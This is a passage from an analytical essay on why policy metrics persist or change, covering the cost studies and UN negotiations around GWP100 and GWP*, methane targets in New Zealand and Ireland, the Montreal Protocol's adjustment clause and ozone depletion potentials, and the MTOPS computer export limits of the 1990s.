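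Harmsen, van den Berg and colleagues (2016), in *How climate metrics affect global mitigation strategies and costs*, ran the same experiment on four models to find out why earlier studies disagreed. They found that the disagreement came mostly from assumptions about methane. A changing metric saves money by delaying methane cuts until they matter most. One model has no foresight and limits how fast methane cuts can grow from year to year, so the delay left too much to do at the end. A changing metric raised costs by up to 5.3 per cent in that model and lowered them by up to 4.7 per cent in a model with foresight.

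*Cost-effective implementation of the Paris Agreement using flexible greenhouse gas metrics* (Tanaka, Boucher and colleagues, 2021) compared GWP100 with the cheapest possible path, which uses Manne and Richels's changing price ratio. Keeping GWP100 permanently raised total costs until 2200 by 1.4 per cent if temperature levelled off at 2°C, and by 4.0 per cent if temperature went well past 1.5°C and governments brought it back down by 2150. Varying the assumptions gave a range of 0.6 to 2.5 per cent for the first case and 2.5 to 5.5 per cent for the second.

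| Study | Comparison | Change in total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reisinger and colleagues | fixed 100-year GTP instead of GWP100 | +5 to +20% |
| Reisinger and colleagues | changing GTP instead of GWP100 | about −5% |
| van den Berg and colleagues | 500-year GWP instead of GWP100 | about +20% |
| Harmsen and colleagues | 20-year GWP instead of GWP100 | −5.7 to +2.6% |
| Harmsen and colleagues | changing GTP instead of GWP100 | −4.7 to +5.3% |
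| Harmsen and colleagues | fixed 100-year GTP instead of GWP100 | +5.6 to +89.6% |
| Tanaka and colleagues | GWP100 instead of the cheapest path | +1.4 to +4.0% |

The 89.6 per cent figure is an extreme case. Harmsen and colleagues gave methane a 100-year GTP of 0.4, a tenth of the value in the IPCC's 2013 assessment, so carbon dioxide emissions in one model had to fall very early to compensate.

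The obvious fixed replacements for GWP100 do not reliably save money. Many campaigners prefer a 20-year horizon because it draws attention to methane, but on Tanaka and colleagues' path back to 1.5°C it added 10.9 per cent to costs, far more than GWP100 did. It leads to spending on deep methane cuts decades before they do most to meet the target. Abernethy and Jackson would still rather use 20 years than 100, but they weigh the gases by their effect up to the peak and leave out costs, while Tanaka and colleagues look for the cheapest way to reach a temperature and stay there.

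The losses also look small beside the savings from having any exchange rate between gases. *Long-Term Multi-Gas Scenarios to Stabilise Radiative Forcing* (van Vuuren, Eickhout and colleagues, 2006) estimated that meeting a forcing limit of 4.5 watts per square metre would cost 40 per cent less by cutting all the gases together than by cutting carbon dioxide alone. The gap between the losses and the savings is wide, although the figures are not strictly comparable because the targets and models differ.

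### A weaker charge of lock-in

These results weaken the claim that lock-in to GWP100 is harmful, because that claim requires an alternative worth switching to. If the purpose is to reach a temperature target cheaply, the best alternatives save a few per cent in theory, and part of that saving depends on investors being able to foresee conditions decades ahead. Tanaka and colleagues' percentages leave out the cost of renegotiating targets and recalculating national accounts. Harmsen and colleagues found no reason to recommend replacing GWP100 as the most common metric in climate policy.

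The studies, however, leave out one kind of harm. In the models, the world reaches the target whichever metric it uses, so a bad metric can only waste money. Real governments make pledges in tonnes of CO2-equivalent, and those pledges don't automatically tighten if the temperature turns out higher than expected. Under a fixed pledge, the error leads to extra warming, as it did in Edwards and Trancik's tests. A low cost in the models therefore doesn't prove that GWP100 does little damage in practice.

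The metric can also cause large transfers between regions even when the average global cost is small. Strefler and colleagues found that it changed carbon prices enough to affect regional costs substantially. Lower prices raised the profits of countries that export fossil fuels, and heavily agricultural regions could see large shifts in permit trading. A country can therefore have good reason to fight over the metric even if the world has little to gain from changing it.

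The economic case for changing the metric gets stronger with time. In Tanaka and colleagues' model, GWP100 is the best of the 20-, 50- and 100-year versions for the next few decades. On the 2°C path, the 50-year version becomes the best shortly before 2050. If temperature overshoots the target, the 20-year version is the best for a period before temperature returns to it. Switching between the three as needed would cut the extra cost on the 1.5°C overshoot path from 4.0 to 2.3 per cent. On this evidence, keeping GWP100 today is defensible on grounds of cost, as long as it can be changed by the middle of the century.

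## Why GWP100 was kept

Governments may need to change GWP100 by mid-century, so it matters why they haven't yet. Since 1997 they have twice raised methane's value in UN rules but kept the index and its 100-year horizon.

### Which layers moved

Each IPCC assessment publishes new global warming potentials. The UN has adopted some of these revisions in its rules, usually years later. The methane values below come from *What is a Global Warming Potential?* (Gillenwater 2010, since updated), a guide for emissions accountants. The decisions come from the UNFCCC's chronology.

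| IPCC assessment | 100-year value for methane | UN decisions to use it | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second (1995) | 21 | 1996, 1997 | optional totals, then Kyoto limits for 2008–2012 |
| Third (2001) | 23 | none | – |
| Fourth (2007) | 25 | 2011, 2013 | Kyoto limits for 2013–2020, and industrialised countries' inventories from 2015 |
| Fifth (2013) | 28 | 2018, 2022 | reports under the Paris Agreement, and all reports under the convention by the end of 2024 |
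| Sixth (2021) | 27.9 | none so far | – |

The fourth assessment's values were four years old when governments adopted them for Kyoto, and eight years old when industrialised countries had to use them in their annual inventories. The fifth assessment's values took eleven years to come into use in some countries. The third assessment's values never entered the rules. In 2002, a year after the IPCC raised methane's value to 23, governments told both industrialised and developing countries to keep using the 1995 values.

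The updates also reached different countries at different times. From 2015, industrialised countries counted a tonne of methane as 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the convention's guidance for developing countries still gave a value of 21. Governments didn't agree to use the same values for all countries until 2022.

Governments also had to choose which GWP100 value to use for methane. The IPCC's fifth assessment gave 28, or 34 if the calculation includes the way methane's warming reduces how much carbon dioxide the land and sea absorb. A reader's comment under Gillenwater's article quotes the IPCC's view that including this effect was likely to give the better estimate. Governments chose 28 and also left out the assessment's separate value of 30 for methane from fossil fuels.

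Together, these revisions raised methane's weight by a third, from 21 to 28. Switching to the fifth assessment's 20-year value would have tripled that to 84. The choice of time horizon, which governments kept at 100 years, therefore affected methane's weight more than the revisions they adopted.

In the Paris Agreement's 2018 rulebook, countries planned for further updates to GWP values. They may use "100-year time-horizon GWP values from a subsequent IPCC assessment report" only after the agreement's members accept them. The same sentence sets the 100-year horizon, so changing it would take a new decision by all the members, though not an amendment to the treaty. Under the 2022 decision, countries may also use "other metrics (e.g. global temperature potential)", but only for supplemental information, and they must name the IPCC report that their values come from.

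### The talks on common metrics

Governments discuss such technical questions in the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice (SBSTA), which prepares decisions for the main climate conferences. They took up "common metrics" there in 2009. In 2011 they acknowledged that global warming potentials "were not designed with a particular policy goal in mind" and that another metric might be preferable for some goals, but they also called the index well defined and still useful. Later that year, the Kyoto Protocol's members asked SBSTA to recommend the most appropriate metric for a third round of emission limits, and to start work by 2015.

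The assessment started on time, but in 2016 governments suspended it until the Kyoto Protocol's members began to consider a third round of commitments, which never came. SBSTA postponed a parallel discussion under the convention in 2016 and again in 2017 to wait for the negotiators of the Paris rulebook. Those negotiators finished in December 2018 with GWP100 in the text, before the body that was supposed to compare the metrics had given its conclusions.

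In 2022 governments agreed to consider by 2028 whether the GWP100 values need updating, and to discuss common metrics again at SBSTA's June 2027 session. According to the UNFCCC's *Report of the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice* (2026), common metrics weren't on the agenda in June 2026. The only methodological items were a data interface and the fuel used in international aviation and shipping. Governments were still waiting for an agreed timeline for the IPCC's seventh assessment, so the 2021 values may still be the newest available in 2028.

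### What kept the index and the horizon in place

**Targets and inventories.** Countries state most of their climate targets in CO2-equivalent, and a new conversion rate could disrupt them. That is why the Kyoto Protocol applied new values only to later limits. This risk justifies waiting for the next round of targets to change the rate, but governments had that chance in 2011 and again when they wrote the Paris rulebook.

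Old inventories were a smaller obstacle, because a government that knows how many tonnes of each gas it emitted can recalculate past years with any fixed index. Meinshausen and Nicholls did this for 191 countries with two methods in "GWP* is a model, not a metric" (2022). Governments also accepted different methane values in different countries' reports for years, which suggests that comparability was not their overriding concern.

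*Making things the same* (MacKenzie, 2009) describes how carbon markets turn different gases into a single commodity. One example is HFC-23, a by-product of making refrigerants. Under Kyoto, factories in developing countries could destroy it and sell the resulting credits to buyers who wanted to emit carbon dioxide. The IPCC put the GWP100 of HFC-23 at 11,700 in 1995, 14,800 in 2007, 12,400 in 2013 and 14,600 in 2021. Destroying 100 tonnes was therefore worth 1.17 million tonnes of carbon dioxide at the first value and 1.48 million at the second. Buyers and sellers would be reluctant to sign a ten-year contract if that rate could change at any moment.

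A 20-year or 50-year index would give traders the stable rate they need just as well as a 100-year one. Traders can also cope with a change if they know the date in advance. In 2011, for example, the parties to the Kyoto Protocol announced that new values would apply from 2013.

**Consensus.** The climate talks still run under draft rules of procedure because governments never agreed on how to vote. They decide by consensus, and when they can't agree, the existing rule stays, which favours whatever metric came first. This can't be the whole explanation, since governments reached consensus on new GWP100 values in 2011, 2013, 2018 and 2022. The UNFCCC's chronology lists repeated postponements but no veto of a replacement for GWP100. Perhaps nobody formally proposed one because everyone expected it to fail, but the chronology doesn't show whether that happened.

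Changing the metric would favour some countries over others. Suppose methane makes up half of one country's CO2-equivalent emissions and a tenth of another's. If a new metric tripled methane's value, the first country's total would double and the second's would rise by only 20 per cent. Livestock farmers and gas producers would have good reason to object.

Some farming groups want a new metric that would make their emissions look smaller. Dwyer cites a report by the Changing Markets Foundation, a campaign group, that 16 industry groups in New Zealand and Britain urged the IPCC in 2020 to use GWP*, which is based on changes in the rate of methane emissions. In 2024 dozens of environmental organisations asked governments and companies not to use GWP*. Some critics of GWP100 would thus give methane more weight and others less, and each side may prefer GWP100 to the other's alternative.

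One explanation is that GWP100 is good enough. The cost studies support this view for the next few decades, since the best alternatives save only a few per cent. Meinshausen and Nicholls add that switching would require governments to spend political capital overhauling policies they negotiated with great difficulty. This is close to Liebowitz and Margolis's argument that an imperfect standard can be worth keeping.

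Governments had a defensible reason to keep GWP100, but they kept it largely by postponing the question. Their reason would be more convincing if they had finished the comparison they asked for in 2011. On present evidence, the GWP100 values are not locked in, and the case that the index and the 100-year horizon are locked in is weak, because no replacement is clearly worth the switch. If one becomes worth it later, governments will have to agree to change the index or the horizon, which they have never done.

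### GWP* and the targets already agreed

GWP* is the closest thing to a test of changing the metric after countries have set their targets. According to the abstract of a 2020 paper by Lynch, Cain and colleagues, reproduced on the food research site TABLE, governments could calculate GWP* from the GWP100 figures they already report. They would only have to add up short-lived and long-lived gases separately.

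Myles Allen, one of the method's inventors, told Dwyer that people are generally happy to call a country climate-neutral once it has cut its carbon dioxide emissions to zero, even though the warming from its past emissions remains. He argued that a methane source declining by 3 per cent a decade is in the same position in terms of temperature. Because "no metric tells you what to do", he thinks a government can accept this and still require its farmers to cut more.

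In 2019, Joeri Rogelj and Carl-Friedrich Schleussner objected that GWP* would be unfair if each country applied it to its own emissions. GWP* responds mainly to changes in emissions, so the result depends heavily on the starting point. The country in the earlier table that cut its methane from 1 million to 0.9 million tonnes a year over two decades counts as minus 4.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. A country that went from 0.1 million to 0.2 million tonnes over the same period counts as plus 13.6 million. The first country gets a credit, although it emits more than four times as much methane. With GWP100, the figures would be 25.2 million and 5.6 million tonnes.

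Cain, Shine and colleagues published a reply, *Comment on 'unintentional unfairness when applying new greenhouse gas emissions metrics'* (2021). Allen answered in his interview with Dwyer that every metric raises the question of how much past warming a country should take responsibility for. That is true, but GWP100 leaves the question to whoever sets the target, while applying GWP* country by country partly settles it in favour of countries that started with high emissions. Rogelj suggested avoiding this by applying GWP* to the whole world and giving each country a methane budget based on its population.

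Meinshausen and Nicholls accept that GWP* predicts temperature well and call it an excellent model. Allen doesn't seem far from this view, since he said people could forget about GWP* and "just use a climate model" instead. But Meinshausen and Nicholls object to using GWP* to run a policy. They argue that a policy metric should show the effect of emitting one more tonne and be steady enough for a government to check its progress each year.

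GWP* produces unsteady totals because it treats every change in methane emissions as if it would last for a century. Meinshausen and Nicholls applied it to New Zealand, where the overall trend from 1990 to 2018 is almost the same as with GWP100. Between 1986 and 1989, however, the country would have reported a fall of 29 or 38 per cent under GWP*, depending on the version, while its total under GWP100 rose by 1.5 per cent. Under GWP*, it would have reported another fall of 20 to 26 per cent between 2012 and 2016. Small changes in methane emissions caused these swings, which would have masked any progress the government made on cars or power stations.

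Their objection about the extra tonne is less clear-cut. A shrinking herd can have a negative total under GWP*, as in the example above, even though the methane it emits this year makes the world warmer than it would otherwise be. But one more tonne of methane this year still adds 128 tonnes of carbon dioxide to the total, and the formula subtracts 120 of them 20 years later. GWP* therefore gives the right sign for a farmer deciding whether to add a cow, although a negative national total is misleading for a minister who reads it as a measure of the harm done that year.

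Switching to GWP* would also change what countries have already promised. Meinshausen and Nicholls explain that temperatures would slowly fall if the world reached net zero under GWP100, but would only stop rising under GWP*. A country could therefore keep the words "net zero by 2050" but do less to meet the target. Meinshausen and Nicholls estimate that all 191 countries with climate pledges would have to rewrite them. Rogelj made the same point to Dwyer, saying that anyone who wants to use GWP* should design the targets around it from the start.

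These objections are strong arguments against replacing GWP100 in existing targets and carbon markets, but much weaker ones against publishing GWP* figures next to the official ones, which Allen recommended to the Irish parliament in 2022.

### New Zealand and Ireland

New Zealand could act on the idea behind GWP* without changing its metric, because it already had a separate target for biogenic methane, which comes mostly from livestock. The law required a cut of 24 to 47 per cent below 2017 levels by 2050. In 2024 the country's Climate Change Commission recommended raising the lower end to 35 per cent.

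The governing parties had meanwhile agreed in their coalition deal to review the target against a principle of "no additional warming", according to the Ministry for the Environment's *Government response to the Climate Change Commission 2050 target review*. The review panel found that a cut of 14 to 15 per cent would be enough if the rest of the world followed a mid-range path that kept warming below 2°C. In October 2025 the government chose a range of 14 to 24 per cent, the top of which was the minimum under the old target. A farming leader quoted in Just Food's *New Zealand cuts biogenic methane emissions targets* welcomed the new range as what was needed, according to research, to stop farmers adding to warming.

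New Zealand's Parliament took the *Climate Change Response (2050 Target and Other Matters) Amendment Act 2025* (2025) through all three readings on 9 December. The Act doesn't mention GWP*. It requires another review by the end of 2040, which must consider what would achieve "no additional global warming" from the country's biogenic methane. A percentage cut in one gas doesn't require a metric for comparing it with other gases, so the government could adopt a weaker target without changing how it reported emissions to the UN.

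Michelle Cain, another of the method's inventors, had seen a related danger in 2019. She calculated that a 24 per cent cut in methane would offset the warming from the rest of New Zealand's emissions, so the country could declare itself climate-neutral almost at once. Meinshausen and Nicholls quote her as if she were recommending this, but it sounds more like a warning in the longer passage that Dwyer prints, where Cain calls it "a free pass to all the other sectors".

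Ireland has no separate methane target of this kind. Its Climate Change Advisory Council proposes five-year limits on all greenhouse gases together. In December 2024 it based them on "temperature neutrality", meaning that the country stops adding to global warming, rather than on net zero measured with GWP100. Price (2025) compares the resulting limit for 2031 to 2035, 160 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, with 151 million in the existing plan. The Council proposed 120 million for the following five years. It still counted emissions in CO2-equivalent and changed only the goal it used to set the limits.

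In *Basing Ireland's carbon budgets on temperature neutrality would undermine obligations* (2025), Moriarty and Daly argued that Ireland's approach would set a precedent because the country is among the world's highest emitters of methane per person. Colm Duffy of the University of Galway told *The Irish Times* (2025) that if every country adopted temperature neutrality, it would seriously jeopardise even the 2°C limit. A study summarised in Carbon Brief's *Why tough methane cuts are crucial for keeping warming ‘well-below’ 2C* (2026) similarly found that net-zero targets for carbon dioxide need stringent methane cuts alongside them.

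Officials were still working on the limits in January 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Climate action plan delayed for second year* (2026). In March, 34 organisations signed Friends of the Earth Europe's *Open letter on the need to reduce agricultural methane pollution* (2026), urging the climate minister, Darragh O'Brien, to reject temperature neutrality. They argued that temperature neutrality conflicts with the European Climate Law, which commits the EU and its members to net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. The Council had conceded that none of the scenarios its advisers modelled would reach net zero by 2050 if measured with GWP100.

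Ireland's coalition government has also promised to press for a new classification of biogenic methane in the EU and internationally, although its agriculture department says this does not mean GWP*. In September 2026, EU agriculture commissioner Christophe Hansen confirmed that the EU was considering reclassifying methane from cattle and said it would rely on scientific advice, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU to review livestock methane amid Irish pressure* (2026).

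There is little scientific basis for separating methane by source. The IPCC's latest 100-year values are 27.9 for methane from livestock and 29.8 for methane leaked from fossil fuel operations, a difference of about 6 per cent. The argument for GWP* depends on whether emissions are rising or falling, so it would apply almost as strongly to a slowly shrinking gas leak as to a slowly shrinking herd.

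## The ozone treaty's clause for adjusting its numbers

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the ozone treaty, limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Governments can change a number in the Protocol by a vote that binds even the countries that voted against it, whereas changing a number in the climate treaties requires consensus. They have used this voting power at seven meetings, mostly to tighten the limits and hardly ever to change the metric that converts amounts of one chemical into equivalent amounts of another.

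### Ozone depletion potentials

A tonne of halon 1301, a fire-extinguishing gas, destroys at least ten times as much ozone as a tonne of CFC-11, a chlorofluorocarbon once used in refrigerators and insulating foam. To add up amounts of different chemicals, the treaty weights each one by its ozone depletion potential (ODP). OzonAction's *Ozone Depleting Potential (ODP) of Refrigerants* (2016), a fact sheet from the UN Environment Programme, defines this as the total ozone loss caused by a given mass of the chemical, divided by the loss caused by the same mass of CFC-11, so CFC-11 has an ODP of 1. The definition puts no time limit on the loss, so negotiators did not have to choose a time horizon as they did for global warming potentials.

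The method of calculation is in *Article 3*, which the Ozone Secretariat publishes online. The Secretariat is the UN office that runs the treaty. For each group of chemicals, a country's consumption is

C = Σ ODP_i × (P_i + I_i − E_i)

where P_i, I_i and E_i are the tonnes of chemical i that the country produced, imported and exported. Suppose that in 1986 an industrialised country produced 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and 400 tonnes of CFC-113, imported 200 tonnes of CFC-11 and exported 300 tonnes of CFC-12. The treaty gives CFC-11 and CFC-12 a value of 1 and CFC-113 a value of 0.8, so

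C = 1 × (1,000 − 300) + 0.8 × 400 + 1 × 200 = 1,220 ODP-tonnes.

From 1994 the country had to stay below a quarter of that, or 305 ODP-tonnes. It could use 305 tonnes of CFC-12 or 381 tonnes of CFC-113, but it could not offset extra CFCs by cutting halons, because halons are in a separate group with their own limit. From 1996 the limit on these CFCs was zero, except for uses that governments agreed were essential.

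Countries report plain tonnes of each chemical, and the Secretariat weights them. Switching to new ODPs would therefore add little reporting work. It would be more awkward for developing countries that receive money to phase out HCFCs, a milder replacement for CFCs, because their funding agreements state the permitted amounts in ODP-tonnes.

### How an adjustment works

Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), as amended, lets governments adjust the ozone-depleting potentials (ODPs), the global warming potentials added in 2016, and the size and timing of the cuts. They must base any adjustment on the expert assessments that Article 6 requires.

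The treaty does not specify who may propose an adjustment. Only its members, called parties, can decide on one, so a proposal presumably needs the support of at least one government. The Secretariat must send the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.

At the meeting, governments must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote of the parties present and voting, if that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. Suppose 100 developing countries and 50 others vote. The developing countries have the required two-thirds by themselves, but they still need votes from at least 26 of the other 50. A country that opposes a proposal may be unable to block it, so it has a reason to bargain.

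Under the original rule, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, so a few big industrial economies could have stopped any change. Governments replaced this requirement with the double majority in the London Amendment (Ozone Secretariat, *Annex II*, 1990).

Once governments have adopted an adjustment, the UN Secretary-General notifies every party, and the change takes effect six months later unless the parties have chosen another date. No national parliament has to ratify it, because each country accepted the procedure when it joined the treaty. The parties can tailor the method and the date to each case. For example, most of the adjustments from the 1995 meeting took effect in August 1996, but those for the pesticide methyl bromide took effect in January 1997.

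An amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. Governments need one to add a new chemical to the treaty, as they did in 2016 with the Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). It took effect in January 2019, after at least 20 parties had ratified it. By October 2026, 175 of the 198 parties had ratified it, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), so 23 were still outside its limits ten years after the deal. By contrast, governments adopted an adjustment on HCFCs in Quito on 9 November 2018, and it took effect a little over seven months later, on 21 June 2019, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018).

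### The expert panels

Three panels carry out the assessments every four years (Ozone Secretariat, *Synthesis of the 2022 assessment reports of the Scientific Assessment Panel*, 2023). The Scientific Assessment Panel studies the ozone layer and the chemicals in the air. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies how extra ultraviolet light affects people and ecosystems. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel examines whether industries can manage without the chemicals, and has committees for particular uses such as foams, fire-fighting and farming.

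At the Quito meeting, the science panel reported an unexpected rise in emissions of CFC-11, which countries were supposed to have phased out. The technology panel reported that affordable alternatives to CFC asthma inhalers were available worldwide. Both findings are in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *30th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2018). Governments thus learn at the same meeting how much damage a chemical is doing and whether its users have alternatives.

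The technology panel also prompted the 2018 adjustment. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/2*, governments acknowledged the panel's report that some users would still need HCFCs after 2020. They then used the power to adjust to loosen controls, allowing limited amounts for servicing existing fire-fighting equipment, making rocket engines and treating burns.

### What governments changed

The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018. All but the 2018 adjustment tightened some limits. In 1999, for example, governments set a timetable for ending the extra CFC production that industrialised countries were still allowed in order to meet developing countries' basic needs. In 2007 they brought forward the phase-out of HCFCs.

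Timetables could change quickly, as the one for methyl bromide did. The table compares the limits for industrialised countries that governments agreed in 1995 with those they agreed two years later. Both sets of limits come from the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*.

| Limit, as a share of 1991 consumption | Start date agreed in 1995 | Start date agreed in 1997 |
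|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2001 | 1999 |
| 50% | 2005 | 2001 |
| 30% | none | 2003 |
| 0, with exemptions | 2010 | 2005 |

The ODPs themselves barely changed. In 1995 governments lowered methyl bromide's from 0.7 to 0.6, apparently the only time they revised one. The revision did not affect how much methyl bromide a country could use, because methyl bromide is the only chemical in its group and each limit is a percentage of the country's own earlier consumption. Changing the ODP therefore changed the limit and the measured consumption by the same proportion.

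Scientists, meanwhile, kept revising their estimates. OzonAction compares the treaty's values with those in successive scientific assessments:

| Chemical | Treaty value | 1998 | 2006 | 2010 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.034 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | 1.1 | 1.20 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Halon 1301 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 15.9 | 15.2 |
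| Methyl bromide | 0.6 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.66 | – |

By 2014 the treaty's values overstated the harm from carbon tetrachloride, a solvent, by about half and understated the harm from halon 1301 by a third. The World Meteorological Organization warned that the values in its 2022 assessment "may differ in some cases" from the treaty's (WMO, 2022).

These errors did little damage because the treaty was reducing its limits to zero. If the 2014 values had applied in the earlier example, the country's 1986 consumption would have been 1,035 ODP-tonnes and its limit from 1994 would have been 259. It could then have used 354 tonnes of CFC-12 instead of 305. The limit fell to zero in 1996, after which the choice of weights made no difference. Carbon tetrachloride, like methyl bromide, is alone in its group, so its outdated value didn't affect its limits.

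HCFCs are a partial exception. Governments set each industrialised country's HCFC ceiling partly as a percentage of its 1989 CFC consumption, and in 1995 they cut that percentage from 3.1 to 2.8. For every 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12 it used in 1989, a country could then use 28 ODP-tonnes of HCFCs, or 509 tonnes of HCFC-22. With the 2014 values, it could have used 601 tonnes of HCFC-22. The old weights made the ceiling stricter in this case, but again only until the phase-out.

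There was also a reason not to follow every new estimate. The scientists' estimate for methyl bromide was 0.37 in 1998 and 0.66 in 2010. If governments had updated the treaty each time, they would have cut the value sharply and then raised it above where it started. The treaty's fixed value of 0.6 ended up close to the later estimate.

The ODPs are outdated but not locked in. Governments could easily have adopted the better values available to them, but would have gained very little by doing so. This is close to Liebowitz and Margolis's first situation, in which an early choice lasts and does no harm. The parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat's account of their November 2026 meeting.

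### Warming potentials in the Kigali Amendment

HFCs replaced CFCs and HCFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. They don't destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments needed a different metric to limit them. They chose GWP100 and wrote a value for each gas into the treaty. The amendment's text, the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex I*, lists values of 1,430 for the common refrigerant HFC-134a, 675 for HFC-32 and 14,800 for HFC-23.

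These figures come from the IPCC's fourth assessment, which was nine years old when governments met in Kigali, although the fifth had been available since 2013. The amendment gives no reason for the choice. Industrialised countries had started using the fourth assessment's values in their inventories under the climate convention only the year before, so keeping the two treaties consistent is a likely explanation.

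The weights matter more for HFCs than they did for CFCs because most HFCs are in one group and the cuts stop short of zero. Industrialised countries must cut to 15 per cent of their baseline by 2036, and developing countries to 20 per cent by 2045 or 15 per cent by 2047, depending on which timetable they follow. If a country's final limit is 1.5 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year, it can use about 1,050 tonnes of HFC-134a or 2,220 tonnes of HFC-32. An error in either gas's weight would distort the choice between them for as long as the limit lasts.

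The amendment added global warming potentials to Article 2(9), so governments can adjust the values by a two-thirds vote with the double majority. This power most clearly covers replacing one 100-year value with a newer one. The treaty's column is headed "100-Year Global Warming Potential", so governments might need another amendment to switch to a 20-year horizon or an index based on temperature.

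Unlike the Kyoto Protocol, the ozone treaty doesn't restrict revised values to later limits, so a revision could change a country's baseline and remaining allowance partway through the phase-down. Governments could reduce the disruption by delaying the revision's start date, but the risk gives companies and officials some reason to keep the existing values.

So far governments have not used the adjustment procedure to change the listed warming potentials, or even to fill in missing ones. Under the amendment, a chemical without a listed warming potential counts as zero until governments add a value by adjustment. HCFC-141 and HCFC-142 had none, which was a problem because part of each country's HFC baseline comes from its past use of HCFCs. If an industrialised country had reported 100 tonnes of HCFC-141, using a warming potential of zero instead of 725 would have cut its baseline by almost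 11,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. In Quito, governments instructed the Secretariat to calculate the baselines with the values of HCFC-141b and HCFC-142b, two closely related chemicals. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports this instruction as part of a decision on reporting forms, although governments were adjusting another part of the treaty at the same meeting.

Changing the existing values might not have improved them for long. The IPCC's estimate for HFC-23, for example, fell in 2013 but had returned close to the treaty's figure by 2021. The next scientific assessment of ozone depletion is due at the end of 2026, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). Governments can then compare the treaty's values with newer estimates again.

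### Why governments kept using the power

Governments used the adjustment procedure when somebody wanted a different limit and industry could meet it. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the larger ones could also sell the replacements. Officials could monitor production and trade without inspecting every refrigerator. The Secretariat notes that HFCs, too, already had substitutes for many uses when governments agreed to limit them.

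The treaty also made tighter limits easier to accept. The London Amendment created a fund to pay developing countries' agreed extra costs, and in November 2026 governments gave it a budget of 695 million dollars for the next three years. Countries that stayed outside the treaty risked losing trade, because members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from them. The treaty also allowed exemptions for the hardest cases. In 2018 Argentina was still getting permission to use methyl bromide on strawberries and tomatoes, 13 years after the phase-out date for industrialised countries and three years after the date for developing countries.

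The adjustment clause's own effect is hard to isolate because governments also adopted five amendments, in 1990, 1992, 1997, 1999 and 2016, and every party has ratified the first four. Governments might well have tightened the limits without the clause, but each change would have applied only to the countries that had ratified it. A similar clause in climate policy would probably have led to fewer cuts, because substitutes often cost more and there are far more producers.

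The clause had the least effect on the metric itself. Governments could change the ODPs as easily as the timetables, and the panels regularly supplied new values, but no country stood to gain much from proposing a change. Even when a metric matters, a power to revise it may go unused for the same reason if the people harmed by its errors have no government to represent them.

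## MTOPS: the computing-power limit on American computer exports

In the 1990s, American companies needed a licence to sell their fastest computers to many foreign countries. Officials decided which computers needed one by their composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). CTP measured a machine's speed, whereas the thresholds in today's AI laws count the total operations used to train a model. Computer makers stood to lose sales whenever the MTOPS limit fell behind the market, while governments had little to gain from revising the ozone treaty's conversion values. Presidents raised the MTOPS limit repeatedly, and in 2006 the government replaced the metric.

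### One number for every computer

The Commerce Department began using MTOPS in 1991, according to *Export Controls* (2000), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The world then had only a few supercomputers, and American firms made almost all of them (McLoughlin and Fergusson, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, 2006). A foreign government could use one to improve its nuclear weapons or manage a battlefield. American officials could not reliably see what a buyer did with a computer, so they used its speed as a proxy.

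The rating had to be easy for exporters to work out, possible for the government to audit, independent of software, and a single number for each computer. These requirements come from *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. A speed test using real programs would not have been independent of software, because tuning a program can double a computer's performance on some tasks.

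Officials therefore rated the hardware by its CTP, the highest speed a computer could reach in theory. The formula counted operations on short numbers as well as long ones. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) pointed out that the rating did not measure a machine's actual performance on a particular task.

### How ordinary machines overtook the limit

In October 1995 the Clinton administration announced it would sort countries into four tiers. Companies could sell to close allies in tier 1 without a licence, but almost nothing to tier 4 countries such as Iran. Most of the later argument concerned tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. The table gives the speed above which an exporter needed a licence, using figures from McLoughlin and Fergusson.

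| Announced | Limit in MTOPS | Buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | all |
| 1994 | 1,500 | all |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | tier 3, civilian (2,000 for military buyers) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | tier 3, civilian (6,500 for military buyers) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | tier 3, civilian |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | tier 3, all |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | tier 3, all |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | tier 3, all |

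The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. Officials mostly based it on what manufacturers were about to sell. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market chip was rated at between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, more than the 1995 limit for military buyers. The industry expected computers with eight newer chips and a rating of 26,000 to be widely available early in 2001, so the administration chose 28,000. Less than five months later it had to triple that limit. The 2002 limit matched the rating of a popular server with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors. By 2004 most new desktop computers were rated at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so some would have needed a licence under the 1995 rules.

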